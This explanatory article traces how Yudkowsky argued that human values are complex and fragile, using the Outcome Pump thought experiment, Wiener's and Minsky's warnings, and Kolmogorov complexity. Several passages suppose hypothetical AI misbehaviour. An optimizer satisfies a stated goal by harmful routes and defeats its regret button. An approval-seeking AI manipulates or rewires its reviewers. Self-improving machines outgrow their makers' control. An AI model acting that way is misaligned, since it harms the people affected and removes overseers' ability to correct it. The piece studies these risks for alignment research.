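# How the complexity and fragility of human value were first argued, 2007–2012

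## The two claims and the setting in which they were made

The complexity of value and the fragility of value are two claims about what people care about. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, argued for both in blog essays between 2007 and 2009, while trying to work out what goal a very powerful AI should have. Complexity of value is the claim that no short description, whether a single principle or a handful of rules, covers everything that people want for its own sake. Fragility of value is the claim that a future would be nearly worthless if whatever steered it lacked any one of certain parts of human value, even if it had all the others.

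A cry for help is an everyday example of the complexity of human value. A woman outside a burning house shouts to a neighbour to get her mother out. Her words leave out nearly everything she wants. She wants her mother alive, unburned and not terrified, and she would like the dog to survive too, but not if saving it would harm her mother. She doesn't need to say this, because the neighbour already cares about much the same things. The burning building comes from Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), where the rescuer is an imaginary machine, the Outcome Pump, that cares about none of these things.

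The usual comparison for fragility is a phone number. Someone who dials nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach a person who is 90% similar to the one she wanted. *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013), a short statement of the position from MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky works, uses his phone number as the example.

The phone number also shows that the two claims are separate, since it is simple, at only ten digits, but still fragile. A city's telephone directory is complex. It runs to hundreds of pages and no short rule generates it, yet it is almost as useful with one entry missing. Human values might resemble the directory, so proving that they need a long description would not prove that they are fragile. The case for fragility has to rest on what would happen if particular values were missing.

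Yudkowsky limited the fragility claim in a way that later summaries sometimes omit. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), he imagined several futures that each lack one value, and wrote that there is more than one value whose loss alone would be fatal, though this is not true of every value. LessWrong's older wiki page *Complexity of value* says more loosely that losing even a small part of our values could lead to results that most people would find unacceptable. This is a weaker claim about the outcome, since an unacceptable future might still contain much that is worth having.

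The labels are also used inconsistently. Yudkowsky made fragility one of three propositions in a newer LessWrong wiki entry, *Complexity of value*, which he last edited in April 2016. Together they support a broader thesis, also called "complexity of value". The other two propositions are that the things we want AIs to achieve involve many independent facts, and that no simple principle compresses those facts. He illustrates fragility with a definition of worthwhile happiness that takes exactly 1,000 bytes. An AI with 950 of those bytes might produce 0% of the value rather than 95%. Someone could accept that the definition is 1,000 bytes long and incompressible, and still expect the 950-byte version to do fairly well.

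### The author, the blogs and the dates

Yudkowsky wrote his early work for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It was founded in July 2000, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of the rationality community*. Within a year it had published his near-book-length treatise *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, dated 15 June (Yudkowsky, 2001), which makes something close to the complexity claim in passing. Yudkowsky briefly summarises what a friendly AI would bring about as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", then adds that this summary makes sense to fellow humans but would not to an immature AI. People, he writes, have "internal cognitive complexity" with which they judge whether an act is friendly. He was hopeful, though, and thought that if an AI could fully understand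 that complexity, its designers might not have to compromise at all.

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), written three years later, was darker in tone. It divided the work into three problems: keeping a goal stable while an AI rewrites itself, choosing something nice for the AI to do, and designing a framework for the goal that does not wipe out humanity along the way. Yudkowsky called the third problem the hard part and ranked the second only midway in difficulty. For the second, he proposed that the AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, wherever those wishes agreed. He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

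The essays that made the two claims familiar appeared on Overcoming Bias, a group blog started in November 2006 about how to correct for the natural biases in human belief. The blog had a few dozen authors, but according to its *About* page most posts came from Yudkowsky and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. Yudkowsky published an essay on means and ends there on 15 November 2007 and "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" nine days later.

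Late in 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued on the blog about whether a self-improving AI could outrun the rest of the world in a short time. MIRI later published the exchange as a book, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. During that argument, on 11 December, Yudkowsky set out his positions without justifying them in *What I Think, If Not Why*. He stated that English sentences such as "make people happy" cannot describe the values of a Friendly AI, and that programmers should not load an AI with things they happen to think good, whether libertarianism, socialism or happiness. Hanson objected in the comments on political grounds, without disputing that values are complex. He argued that a procedure for combining everybody's wishes is still the builders' own preference, and that many people would see an attempt to put the world under its control as an act of war.

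"Value is Fragile" followed on 29 January 2009. In LessWrong's archive, it comes after weeks of essays on what would make a future enjoyable to live in, a subject Yudkowsky named Fun Theory, and one day before the first instalment of his story about aliens with their own moralities. The essay offers vivid cases and a firm conclusion, but by Yudkowsky's own account most of the argument is elsewhere. He estimated that the full defence ran through 75% of his posts on Overcoming Bias, which went back two years, and would take more than a day to summarise.

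According to the EA Forum, Yudkowsky founded the community blog LessWrong in early March 2009 and used his Overcoming Bias essays as its first content. This is why some essays on LessWrong are dated earlier than the site itself. The website Read the Sequences also reproduces the Overcoming Bias essays.

Versions for academic readers came soon after. Yudkowsky's *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011) is a six-page paper in the proceedings of a conference on artificial general intelligence. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (2012), by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, discusses the difficulty of specifying human values.

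### The terms

The essay of 15 November 2007, *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, supplies most of the vocabulary. A terminal value is something a person wants for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something a person wants only because of what it leads to. Yudkowsky's example is a man who wants to give his sister penicillin because he expects it to cure her pneumonia. If he came to believe the drug would kill her, he would fight to keep it away from her. Her survival is the terminal value. Yudkowsky thinks people get confused when they talk about goals in the abstract partly because English uses the word "want" for both kinds of value.

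To make the difference sharp he described an idealised decision-maker. It has a set of possible actions, a set of possible outcomes, a probability for each outcome given each action, and a utility function, which is a rule that gives every outcome a number, higher for outcomes the decision-maker prefers. It scores each action *a* by multiplying the utility of every outcome *o* by the probability of that outcome and adding up the results:

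EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

It then takes the action with the highest score, or expected utility. Suppose the sister's survival has a utility of 100 and her death 0. If she survives with probability 0.9 on penicillin and 0.2 without it, giving her the drug scores 90 and withholding it scores 20, so the brother gives it to her. If the two probabilities were reversed, he would withhold it. His utility function is the same in both cases. Terminal values are in the utility function, U, while instrumental values change with the probabilities, which represent beliefs about what causes what.

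U ranks outcomes in the world. A mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck gains no pleasant feeling by it. On Yudkowsky's account, she acts to bring about a future in which her son is alive, because her utility function rates his being alive highly. He admitted that the scheme is absurdly simple and that no real mind could compute it. People also have no tidy utility function they can read off, and Yudkowsky wrote that we do not know our own values and can only search for them with error-prone methods. Any claim about the length of "the" human utility function is therefore about an idealisation, namely what people would prefer after they had examined and corrected their own judgements.

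An optimizer is any process that steers the world towards outcomes that rank high on some criterion. Yudkowsky came to prefer the language of optimization for AI because it doesn't suggest a human-like mind. In 2004 he remarked that "Friendly Really Powerful Optimization Process" would be more accurate than "artificial intelligence".

Yudkowsky's stock example of an optimizer with an alien criterion is the paperclip maximizer, an imagined AI whose only terminal value is the number of paperclips. It takes whichever action leads to the most paperclips. It bears people no malice, but they matter to it only insofar as they help or hinder that goal. Friendly AI, at the other extreme, is his name for a self-improving AI built so that its effects are good for humanity. In 2001 he specified that the term described the AI's behaviour, not any particular mechanism, such as a copy of the human instinct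 for friendship.

### What the claims add to the possibility of a paperclip maximizer

The possibility of a paperclip maximizer is a separate claim, and its best-known version is the "orthogonality thesis" of the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) defended the view that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. The decision-maker above shows why this is at least coherent, since greater intelligence improves its probabilities and its search for actions without correcting U.

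Orthogonality implies that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily turn out good unless someone made it so, but it leaves open how hard that would be. Yudkowsky argued in his 2016 wiki entry that if the right goal were hardly longer to specify than the goal of making as many diamonds as possible, paperclip maximizers would still be possible, but a good AI might be fairly easy to build. Complexity of value is the further claim that the right goal is far longer than that. In a footnote, Bostrom likewise denied that his orthogonality thesis makes it easy in practice to give a superintelligence a goal that respects human beings. He thought that goals such as counting the grains of sand on a beach would be easier to build in than a human-like set of values, though he said this only in passing, without arguing for it.

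So the difficulty of building a good AI also depends on how long the right goal is and how much error it tolerates. If the goal were short, designers could write it down and check it line by line. They would still have to keep it stable while the AI modified itself, which Yudkowsky regarded as a serious engineering problem, but they would know what they were trying to preserve. If the goal were long but tolerated errors, like the telephone directory, they could write down as much as they could think of, get a decent future from a decent draft, and improve the draft later. The alarming case is a long goal that tolerates little error, because well-meaning people could describe nearly all of what matters, build an AI that pursued their description faithfully, and lose almost everything. MIRI's 2013 statement compares Friendly AI to a threshold that a project either clears or misses, rather than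 a scale on which each 10% improvement in the goal leads to a better future.

Complexity alone is enough to make carelessness dangerous, because if the right goal takes a great deal of information to describe, an AI with a randomly chosen utility function is very unlikely to have that goal. Near-misses are dangerous only if value is also fragile, so rejecting fragility alone still removes much of the argument's force.

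Both claims also explain why Yudkowsky spent so little time on villains. If the good goal is hard to specify, the intentions of the people who build the AI do not determine the outcome, and in the 2008 list for Hanson he described good intentions as common and easy to have. His larger aim was a future much better than the present, with Friendly AI only as a means to it, according to a summary, reposted on LessWrong by MinibearRex (2013), of an essay from February 2009.

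In the 2016 entry, the complexity claim applies only to an AI that has to be complete when its makers finish it, without studying human beings any further. It does not cover an AI that works out what people value by studying them. Yudkowsky had tried to specify an AI of that kind in coherent extrapolated volition, which he proposed three years before "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". Neither claim is about what a machine could find out. In a note he added to the essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky denied ever having argued that a superintelligence would struggle to understand or predict human values. He wrote that the length of the description matters for what it would take to get such a machine to want what people want.

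## The Outcome Pump and the unstated conditions inside a wish

The Outcome Pump in "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes" is a small time machine with sensors attached. It is not an AI, as Yudkowsky pointed out in a note of May 2024. Its owner sets a condition, and the pump keeps resetting time until the condition comes true. In Yudkowsky's first example, the owner points the sensors at a coin, sets the pump to reset until the coin lands heads, flips it, and sees heads. Nobody experiences the coin landing tails, because in the story's physics a future that ends in a reset is inconsistent and never happens.

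Nothing inside the pump represents why anybody would want heads, so the owner gets the stated condition and whatever happens to come with it.

### Resets and odds

The owner can also give the pump a future function, which sets a probability of reset for each outcome. In Yudkowsky's example, a 99% chance of reset after heads and a 1% chance after tails turn even odds into odds of 99 to 1 in favour of tails. He does not state the general rule, but it follows if every rerun is a fresh draw from the same possibilities. Let *p*(*o*) be the prior probability of an outcome *o*, meaning its probability without the pump, and let *r*(*o*) be its reset probability. A single run ends in *o* and escapes a reset with probability *p*(*o*) × (1 − *r*(*o*)). All other runs start again with the same odds, so the final probability is that product divided by the sum of the products for every possible outcome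 *x*:

P(*o*) = *p*(*o*) × (1 − *r*(*o*)) / Σ *p*(*x*) × (1 − *r*(*x*))

For the coin, heads scores 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005 and tails scores 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, which gives the 99 to 1.

Only the ratios between the scores affect the odds of each outcome. If the owner makes every outcome a thousand times less likely to escape a reset, the odds stay the same, but the pump needs a thousand times as many resets. It can't keep resetting forever, because Yudkowsky stipulates that if the owner asks for something too unlikely, the machine will suffer a mechanical failure first.

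### The burning building

Yudkowsky then imagines a user in a wheelchair who has the pump in a pocket and whose elderly mother is inside a burning building, with no one near enough to hear a shout. The pump doesn't take instructions in English, but it has 3D scanners and some pattern-matching software. The user holds up a photograph of the mother's head and shoulders, has the software identify the rest of her body as whatever is joined to them, and sets the future function so that the chance of a reset falls as she gets farther from the centre of the building. The user shouts "Get my mother out of the building!" for luck and presses Enter. The gas main explodes, and the blast throws the mother's shattered body through the air, away from the centre of the building at high speed.

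This is an excellent result by the measure the user entered. The user wanted her to live but asked for distance. In nearly every rescue a person would think of, she ends up both far away and alive.

Whether such a pump would blow up the building depends on how steeply the future function rises with distance, which Yudkowsky doesn't specify. Suppose an ordinary rescue has a prior probability of 0.2 and leaves the mother 30 metres from the centre, while an explosion has a prior of one in a million and throws her 150 metres. The scores below omit a constant that cancels because it is the same for both outcomes.

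| How the chance of escaping a reset depends on distance | Rescue | Explosion | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises in proportion to distance | 0.2 × 30 = 6 | 0.000001 × 150 = 0.00015 | 40,000 to 1 for the rescue |
| Rises tenfold every 10 m | 0.2 × 10³ = 200 | 0.000001 × 10¹⁵ = 1,000,000,000 | 5 million to 1 for the explosion |
| Zero within 20 m, the same everywhere beyond | 0.2 | 0.000001 | 200,000 to 1 for the rescue |

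The two outcomes are equally likely when the rise is about 2.8 times every 10 metres. If the rise is steeper, the explosion is more likely.

Yudkowsky gives one numerical example of a graded future function, and it is mild. To get the most out of a mysterious machine that dispenses money, he suggests a reset probability of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, which makes the $100 outcome ten times as likely to escape a reset. He says this tends to produce an outcome as high as possible, but it only multiplies the odds of $100 against $10 by ten. If the machine normally paid out $100 once for every thousand times it paid $10, it would now do so once for every hundred. The same setting applied to the mother's distance would favour the rescue.

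Some readers have objected that only wishes for improbable things are dangerous. Firefighters bring people out of burning buildings far more often than gas explosions throw them out, so a pump that only reweights what might have happened anyway should usually produce a rescue by firefighters. The table supports the objection to that extent. But a proportional setting doesn't help the mother much. If she stays about 5 metres from the centre in all the other futures, those futures score 0.8 × 5 = 4 against 6 for the rescue, and her chance of getting out rises only from 20% to 60%. The cut-off at 20 metres works much better and still keeps the chance of an explosion negligible.

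Even so, a cut-off guards only against very unlikely outcomes, and some bad outcomes are ordinary. Suppose the mother falls from a window and lands beyond the 20-metre line in one future out of twenty. Falls then score 0.05 and rescues 0.2, so using the pump results in her death one time in five. If the user forgets to set a time limit, the most likely way for her to cross the line may be for a crew to carry her body out the next morning.

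The other difficulty is that people would use an Outcome Pump mainly when an ordinary rescue was very unlikely. Yudkowsky's user has nobody to call. If the prior probability of a rescue is one in a hundred million, then even with the cut-off, the explosion is a hundred times as likely as the rescue. The objection is correct about wishes that were already likely to come true, but people need the pump least for those.

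Readers have also disagreed about where the prior probabilities come from. If a reset replays only the quantum events after the user presses Enter, little may change within a few minutes except through processes that amplify tiny disturbances. Some readers think the best example is a chemical chain reaction in the building, and others think it is a firefighter's decision to set out early. Yudkowsky's story does not settle the matter. He jokes that a powerful enough pump might have aliens turn up nearby at the right moment, and they would have had to set off long before anyone pressed Enter.

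The explosion happens only if the measure ranks outcomes wrongly and the pump applies enough pressure to reach the outcomes where the ranking is badly wrong. Yudkowsky's essay is almost entirely about the measure, and most of the thinking about pressure came from its readers.

### Buttons for regret and approval

The pump comes with a safeguard, an Emergency Regret Button on its side. Every future function automatically gives a reset probability of nearly 1 to futures in which the user presses the button. In the story, the user has barely begun to reach for it when a flaming beam drops from the sky and kills them too.

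The beam that kills the user before they can press the button follows from the pump's rule. Suppose that the user survives and presses the button in 999 explosions out of 1,000, and that falling debris kills the user first in the remaining one. Suppose also that only one in a million futures with a pressed button escapes a reset. Among the explosions that the pump does not reset, the user is then killed in about a thousand for every one in which the button is pressed. With the steep future function from the table, the button reduces the odds in favour of an explosion from 5 million to 1 to about 5,000 to 1. But the button penalises only futures in which it is pressed, and a user who regrets the outcome may be unable to reach the button.

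One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggested reversing the button, so that the pump would reset unless a satisfied user typed in a long password. The commenter admitted that the user's brain might be spontaneously rewired to hate the mother, but thought a proper rescue far more likely. This is right as long as a proper rescue is reasonably probable to begin with, because a long password makes accidental approval extremely rare. Another commenter wanted the genie to take any path that ended with the user thanking it "without coercion", and a reader replied that defining coercion was as big a job as the original one. A ban on tampering with the user's brain would still allow a very persuasive argument that the user had never really wanted the mother to live.

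A LessWrong newcomer writing as quinesie described an "Outcome Pump 2.0" that resets unless its "Accept Outcome" button is pressed within a set time. The corresponding AI would model the world, show people the outcome it projected and wait for them to approve. quinesie expected nothing worse than a stream of inane proposals. Others answered that something might fall on the button, such as a brick from a collapsing building, or that an AI might turn everyone into blissful idiots who pressed it constantly. quinesie granted that an object could fall on the pump's button, but thought such accidents posed little risk in the AI version, where pressing the button stands for people accepting a proposal and the AI's only motive would be to model the world accurately.

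But quinesie's AI was to keep calculating until people stopped rejecting its proposals, which is also a filter, one that lets through plans that look good to the reviewers whether or not they are good. This filter is much weaker than the pump's, since a panel might read a hundred proposals while the pump runs through millions of futures, so the design is probably safer than the original, but still not safe. A reader in the same thread recalled that Yudkowsky had suggested something similar in 2004, in which a "Last Judge" would review what a Friendly AI planned to do and decide whether it could go ahead. Yudkowsky meant this as an extra check on an AI whose designers had already tried to get its goals right.

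### Patches

The user could instead try to forbid explosions by giving a reset probability of nearly 1 to any future in which the building's materials spread over too large a volume. In Yudkowsky's story, the mother then falls out of a second-storey window and breaks her neck. He next drafts a mock wish to move her outside the boundaries of the burning building, but not by exploding it, crumbling its walls so that it no longer has boundaries, or waiting until it has burned down and a worker can take out her body.

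To add each exception, the user imagines a future, sees that the mother dies in it, and forbids the event that led to her death. People work out that blowing up a building with their mother inside is a bad idea when the case arises, from what they care about and what they expect to happen. Their brains don't already store that statement. A user who enters such verdicts one at a time records the results of judgement without the means of producing them, and the wish grows into a lookup table with a separate entry for every possible course of events. Even if only twenty yes-or-no facts about a rescue mattered, the user would have more than a million combinations to judge.

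Yudkowsky compares this with "Artificial Addition", his earlier parable about building an expert system for arithmetic by typing in sums one at a time, such as fifteen plus fifteen is thirty. A table covering every pair of whole numbers below 1,000 has a million entries and still wouldn't include 1,000 plus 1, whereas a short procedure for carrying digits replaces the whole table. The comparison shows why more patches are the wrong remedy, but it is misleading about what should replace them, because the procedure for addition is tiny and Yudkowsky thinks that whatever generates human verdicts is finite but huge.

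Many of these judgments are also comparisons, which a list of forbidden events can't express. A giant purple monster that appears from nowhere and carries the mother to safety is better than letting her burn but worse than a firefighter who walks her out. A wormhole that drops her on a desert island is better than her death, but she would lose her family and friends. Yudkowsky asks whether it would be all right for a convicted murderer to die in her place, or two, and whether it matters if the murderer dies trying to save her. Would her life be worth the loss of every copy and memory of Bach's Little Fugue in G minor? What if she had a terminal illness and would die in eighteen months anyway? Most people have never considered these questions, and the user in the story didn't consider them when setting the distance.

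Yudkowsky argues that the wish seems safer than it is because people do not consider plans they would find abhorrent. His evidence comes from biology. Some early biologists, among them Wynne-Edwards, Allee and Brereton, believed in group selection, the idea that evolution can favour traits because they help a whole group. They expected selection for small populations to produce animals that held back from breeding. When experimenters selected for small populations in the laboratory, they got cannibals that ate immature females in particular. This is obvious in hindsight, since an animal that eats others' young leaves more descendants than one that gives up breeding. The theorists had thought only of solutions they would have used themselves. This is one case, chosen after the fact, and the selection was strong, as the pump's must be to produce the explosion. Still, it is the only example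 in the essay that actually happened, and the people who made the mistake were specialists.

The mock wish parodies the Open-Source Wish Project, a collective attempt to word wishes so carefully that a malicious genie could find no loophole. Yudkowsky opens the essay with a passage from the project's "Wish For Immortality 1.1", in which the wisher asks for an apparently normal, healthy version of the current body that heals unusually fast and suffers no disabling illness for more than ten days in a row or fifteen days in a year. The passage also asks that this body contain the wisher's "current mental state", which a literal genie could grant by preventing the wisher from ever having another thought. Yudkowsky called the project futile, except as an illustration of how not to think about genies. Its drafters were preparing for an enemy who would look for the worst loophole. The pump has no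 ill will, so it produces loopholes only as often as their prior probabilities and the future function allow, but at the steep setting in the table this is still often enough to be a problem.

### Earlier warnings about granted wishes

Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, had drawn the same moral from the same kind of tale 47 years earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) retold "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man uses a magic talisman to wish for £200. An official from the factory where his son works soon arrives to say that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. Wiener said that such stories assume magic is literal-minded, and he expected something similar of machines. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may go bankrupt with a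 warehouse full of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener also imagined a machine that learned from war games when to push the button in a real war. If the rules for winning the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might win on points even if the country did not survive.

Wiener limited his warning to machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once they have started them, because the action is too fast and irrevocable. With such a machine, he wrote, we had better be sure that the purpose we put into it is the one we really desire and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". His main worry was the mismatch in speed between machines and the people supervising them. The owner of the bottle factory could have saved himself by looking in the warehouse. Yudkowsky's Regret Button gives the user the kind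 of control Wiener had in mind, but in the story it fails for a reason Wiener did not discuss. The pump affects everything that happens, including whether the user lives to press the button.

Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research, returned to the tales in an afterword for the November 1984 printing of Vinge's novel *True Names* (1981). Minsky (1984) predicted that people would stop writing programs step by step and would instead express their intentions to "intention-understanding programs", which would write the code. He thought this risky because the more freedom we give a servant to choose the means, the more we expose ourselves to accidents in which it has misread our goals, and we may find out too late to turn back. His argument is close to Yudkowsky's about unforeseen routes, but it concerns a servant instead of a time machine.

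Minsky's second worry is more fundamental than anything in "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes". He argued that people deceive themselves when they think they know what they want and merely can't express it clearly, because this assumes a pure and simple self in the mind with unmixed wishes of its own. He suggested that anyone offered three wishes by a genie would use the first to ask what they wanted most. When Minsky revised the piece for the web as *Afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel, True Names*, he put it more bluntly: "Our goals themselves are ambiguous." Yudkowsky assumes that there is a definite, if very long, description of all the judgements that the user would make. If Minsky is right, part of that description may not exist until somebody asks the user for a judgement.

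### How far the conclusion reaches

Yudkowsky said how much a wish would have to contain to be safe, which neither Wiener nor Minsky had done: "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality." He reasons that a powerful genie can reach a stated goal by more routes than anyone can foresee. A nuclear weapon would move the mother farther than a gas main explosion could, and throwing her out of the Solar System would move her farther still. Since the user cannot predict which route the genie will take, or which value will be needed to rule it out, the wish has to include all of the user's values.

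This leaves three kinds of genie. The first kind shares the user's values, so the user can safely say, "I wish for you to do what I should wish for," though the wish is superfluous because such a genie would already be doing it. The second kind, which includes the Outcome Pump, is unsafe for any wish. The third kind is not very powerful or intelligent. Muehlhauser and Helm later presented another genie, the Golem Genie, to academic readers.

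Yudkowsky sets the weak genies apart, conceding that his conclusion does not cover them. A lift, for example, takes a very short instruction, the number of a floor, and has no information about human morality. It is safe because it can do only a few things and its designers have checked them all.

Limited tasks are a harder case for Yudkowsky, because a machine can be very good at them. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play, checkers programs that learned from experience could beat the people who had programmed them, using tactics nobody had foreseen. Their goal was to win at checkers, and they were harmless because they could only move pieces on a board. Wiener's war machine could have had an equally short goal and pushed a real button. "Not very powerful" therefore has to mean that the machine is limited in what it can affect, however clever it is within those limits. Yudkowsky's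 conclusion holds for devices that can reach their goal by any physical route, as the Outcome Pump can, but very few existing tools can do that.

A commenter named Eric objected that nobody would ever encounter such a device. People design a technology with a result in mind and refine it until users know how to get that result, whereas Yudkowsky's pump had no such history. He added that few people would buy a product that killed their families. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough Outcome Pump could bring a more powerful one into existence, which could then do the same. Past a certain threshold, the machine would become stronger than its makers, and what they had learned by trial and error would no longer apply. He gave the example of natural selection, which lost control in this way when it produced human beings.

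Eric is right about tools that fail often, visibly and on a small scale, which includes most tools people have made. Yudkowsky's reply is about a device that builds its own successors, which the pump in the burning-building story never does. Their disagreement therefore depends on whether the serious failures would come early enough, and be small enough, for people to learn from them. A story about a time machine can't settle that question, which was much of what Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about roughly a year later.

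Eric also suggested that the pump could favour futures that disturb little, since people who make a wish take it for granted that everything else will stay roughly as it was. He proposed that the mass leaving the building should be as close as possible to the mother's weight. That rules out the explosion and the nuclear weapon, but a fall from the window would meet the condition exactly.

Other commenters questioned whether a safe genie has to share all of a person's values. One asked for a genie that would interpret wishes as the wisher does. Another replied, echoing Minsky's worry, that large parts of "your interpretation" may not exist until someone puts a case to you. A third pointed out that mistakes in such cases would hardly matter. Someone who wishes for a long life may have no settled preference between 200 years with a 20% risk of a painful death and 201 years with a 21% risk, and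 will not much mind which the genie picks. The same person would strongly object to becoming a fungal colony, but a genie could easily work that out. If the difficult cases are mostly unimportant, an imperfect genie could still be worth having. Similarly, a neighbour who runs into the burning building can help the person outside even though the two probably disagree about Bach and about murderers.

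One commenter wrote that even a genie with exactly our standards might go wrong, because we have only ever used those standards to choose among options within human reach. Tastiness was a fair guide to healthy food until manufacturers could search a much wider range of recipes for whatever tasted best. A genie would search a far wider range than any manufacturer, and the outcomes it found might score highly by our standards but lack good qualities that had always accompanied high scores before.

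That no wish is safe also doesn't mean that no wish is worth making. One commenter hoped to have the nerve to use the pump if their mother were in the fire and they had no other way to reach her, since a bad chance was better than none. Another replied that the harm might extend beyond the building. For example, a military aircraft carrying a nuclear weapon could crash nearby, and a device that responded only to the mother's distance from the building would do nothing to prevent it.

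Yudkowsky accepts the short sentence "Do what I should wish for" as a safe wish if the genie already has a morality or can consult the user's. In that case, the user does not have to recite an entire morality. Yudkowsky's claim is about how much information the wish and the genie must contain between them, so a wish can be brief only if the genie supplies the rest.

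## What it means to say that values are complex

The claim that a wish must contain an entire human morality is about quantity, so it needs a measure. Yudkowsky used Kolmogorov complexity, a measure from computer science defined as the length of the shortest program that produces an object.

### Measuring by program length

Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, define the measure for strings of 0s and 1s, which can encode any text, picture or table:

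K(*x*) = the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and then halts

Any data the program needs counts towards its length.

The first million binary digits of pi look patternless, but a program of a few hundred characters can compute them, so their complexity is at most a few thousand bits. A record of a million coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, looks much the same, but almost certainly no program much shorter than the record can print it. There are 2^1,000,000 possible records and fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each program prints at most one record. The chance that some program more than 20 bits shorter than the record can print it is therefore less than one in a million.

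Program length also depends on the programming language. Usually this matters little, because anyone can run a Java program on a LISP system by putting a translator in front of it. An object's complexity in the two languages therefore differs by at most a constant, roughly the length of the translator, which becomes negligible as strings get longer. But human values are a single, fixed object, and Grünwald and Vitányi caution that it means little to say that a particular object has a complexity of some number of bits. Someone could invent a language in which the one-letter program H prints a complete account of human values. Human values would be very simple in that language because the translator would contain all the information.

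The complexity claim therefore assumes an ordinary programming language with nothing about people built into it. English is closer to the invented language, since the phrase "make people happy" is short only if the listener already knows what people and happiness are. The philosopher William Frankena listed things people value for their own sake in a single long English sentence. In his 2016 wiki entry for the website Arbital, Yudkowsky denied that this list would fit in a page of Python.

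Nobody can calculate how complex human values are, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary string. A search may find ever shorter descriptions, but the searcher generally can't tell whether the latest is close to the shortest possible. A one-page program that captured human values would refute the claim that they are complex. Every attempt to write one has failed, which supports the claim but doesn't prove it.

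### What the program would have to describe

In "The Hidden Complexity of Wishes", Yudkowsky reasoned that a message covering every judgement a person would make would be finite but not small, since a brain is not infinitely complicated. The essay claims nothing more precise about the message's length. If the message were infinite, nobody could ever finish giving an AI human values. Because it is not small, the Outcome Pump user's wish fails, as it specifies only whom to move and how far.

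Counting every judgement, however, includes those people make when they are tired or prejudiced or have misunderstood the question, and few people would want an AI to inherit those. A list of terminal values should be much shorter. Contributors to LessWrong's older wiki page point out that the desire to survive produces innumerable actions and subgoals, so that one desire summarises much, though not all, of a person's behaviour. They also allow that perhaps only some values are morally relevant, and that those might form a manageable set. Other writers would measure the values a person would hold after long reflection. These might be fewer, or they might be more detailed if reflection revealed distinctions the person had never noticed.

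Yudkowsky's 2016 entry gives a more practical test, under which the claim is true if builders have no reliable way to find a short goal that would lead an AI to achieve enough of the possible value. A goal that is good enough may be far shorter than an exact description of human judgement. Even if reproducing human judgement were proven to take a billion bits, a safe goal might take only a thousand. To conclude that a safe goal must also be long, Yudkowsky needs the further claim that value is fragile.

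### Attempts at a number

Yudkowsky gave no figure in 2007, and he stipulated the 1,000 bytes in his 2016 example. One LessWrong commenter offered a first estimate of about 70 megabytes, or 560 million bits, which is the size of the compressed human genome. The commenter reasoned that biologists can treat most creatures as maximising their own genes, so a description of the genes describes the goal. But people's use of contraception shows that they do not have this goal, so the estimate gives the length of the wrong one.

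Genomes are more useful for setting an upper limit, as in the later LessWrong post *Kolomogorov complexity of human values*. Its limit consists of the human genome, the genomes of enough crops to support farming and some basic biochemical data, assuming unlimited computing power. In principle, a computer with that information could simulate people and consult them. A commenter on a similar proposal objected that it leaves out some of the information needed, because the program must also specify which part of the people to consult and how to recognise the right answer.

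With infinite computing power, the limit can fall much further. According to *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, a few bits would then be enough, since very simple physical laws ultimately generated everything that shaped human values. Another LessWrong writer suggested simulating evolution. If only one run in a trillion produced a society with acceptable morals, specifying which run to use would add just 40 bits to the simulation program. Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on how long a program runs, so human values might be simple by the strict definition.

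Yudkowsky anticipated this in the 2016 entry, where he imagined a tiny machine that finds human values by rerunning evolutionary histories, creating and discarding a hundred billion intelligent species. He excluded it because it would need an unrealistic amount of computing and would treat the simulated beings unacceptably. His claim is therefore about descriptions that a practical computer could use. The 40 bits also have a drawback, since nobody could choose the right run without already being able to recognise good morals.

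A commenter on the entry doubted that the amount of complexity makes much difference to policy. The commenter argued that even if everyone were certain they wanted only diamonds, they would still not be ready to commit irrevocably to one written definition of that goal. Another commenter answered that it matters which questions are complex. If the only hard ones were about humanity's distant future, people could safely use an AI for limited jobs in the meantime, but not if it were also hard to have the AI paint every car pink without it going on to fill galaxies with pink cars.

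### Writing values out and pointing to them

A program can be much shorter if it has something to copy from. Conditional Kolmogorov complexity, the subject of Vitányi's *Conditional Kolmogorov Complexity and Universal Probability* (2012), is the length of the shortest program that prints *x* when it gets another string, *y*, free of charge:

K(*x* | *y*) = the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x*, given *y*

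If *y* is a file containing the million coin flips, the program only has to copy the file, so it needs very few bits even though the record is a million bits long.

Human brains and libraries both hold a great deal of information about human values. An AI that could study either might need only a short instruction pointing to that information, and coherent extrapolated volition was an attempt at such an instruction. How short the instruction can be depends on what the data already contain. One commenter remarked that a single number may pick out the concept of an elephant inside a trained language model, but an alien who had never heard of elephants would learn nothing from that number.

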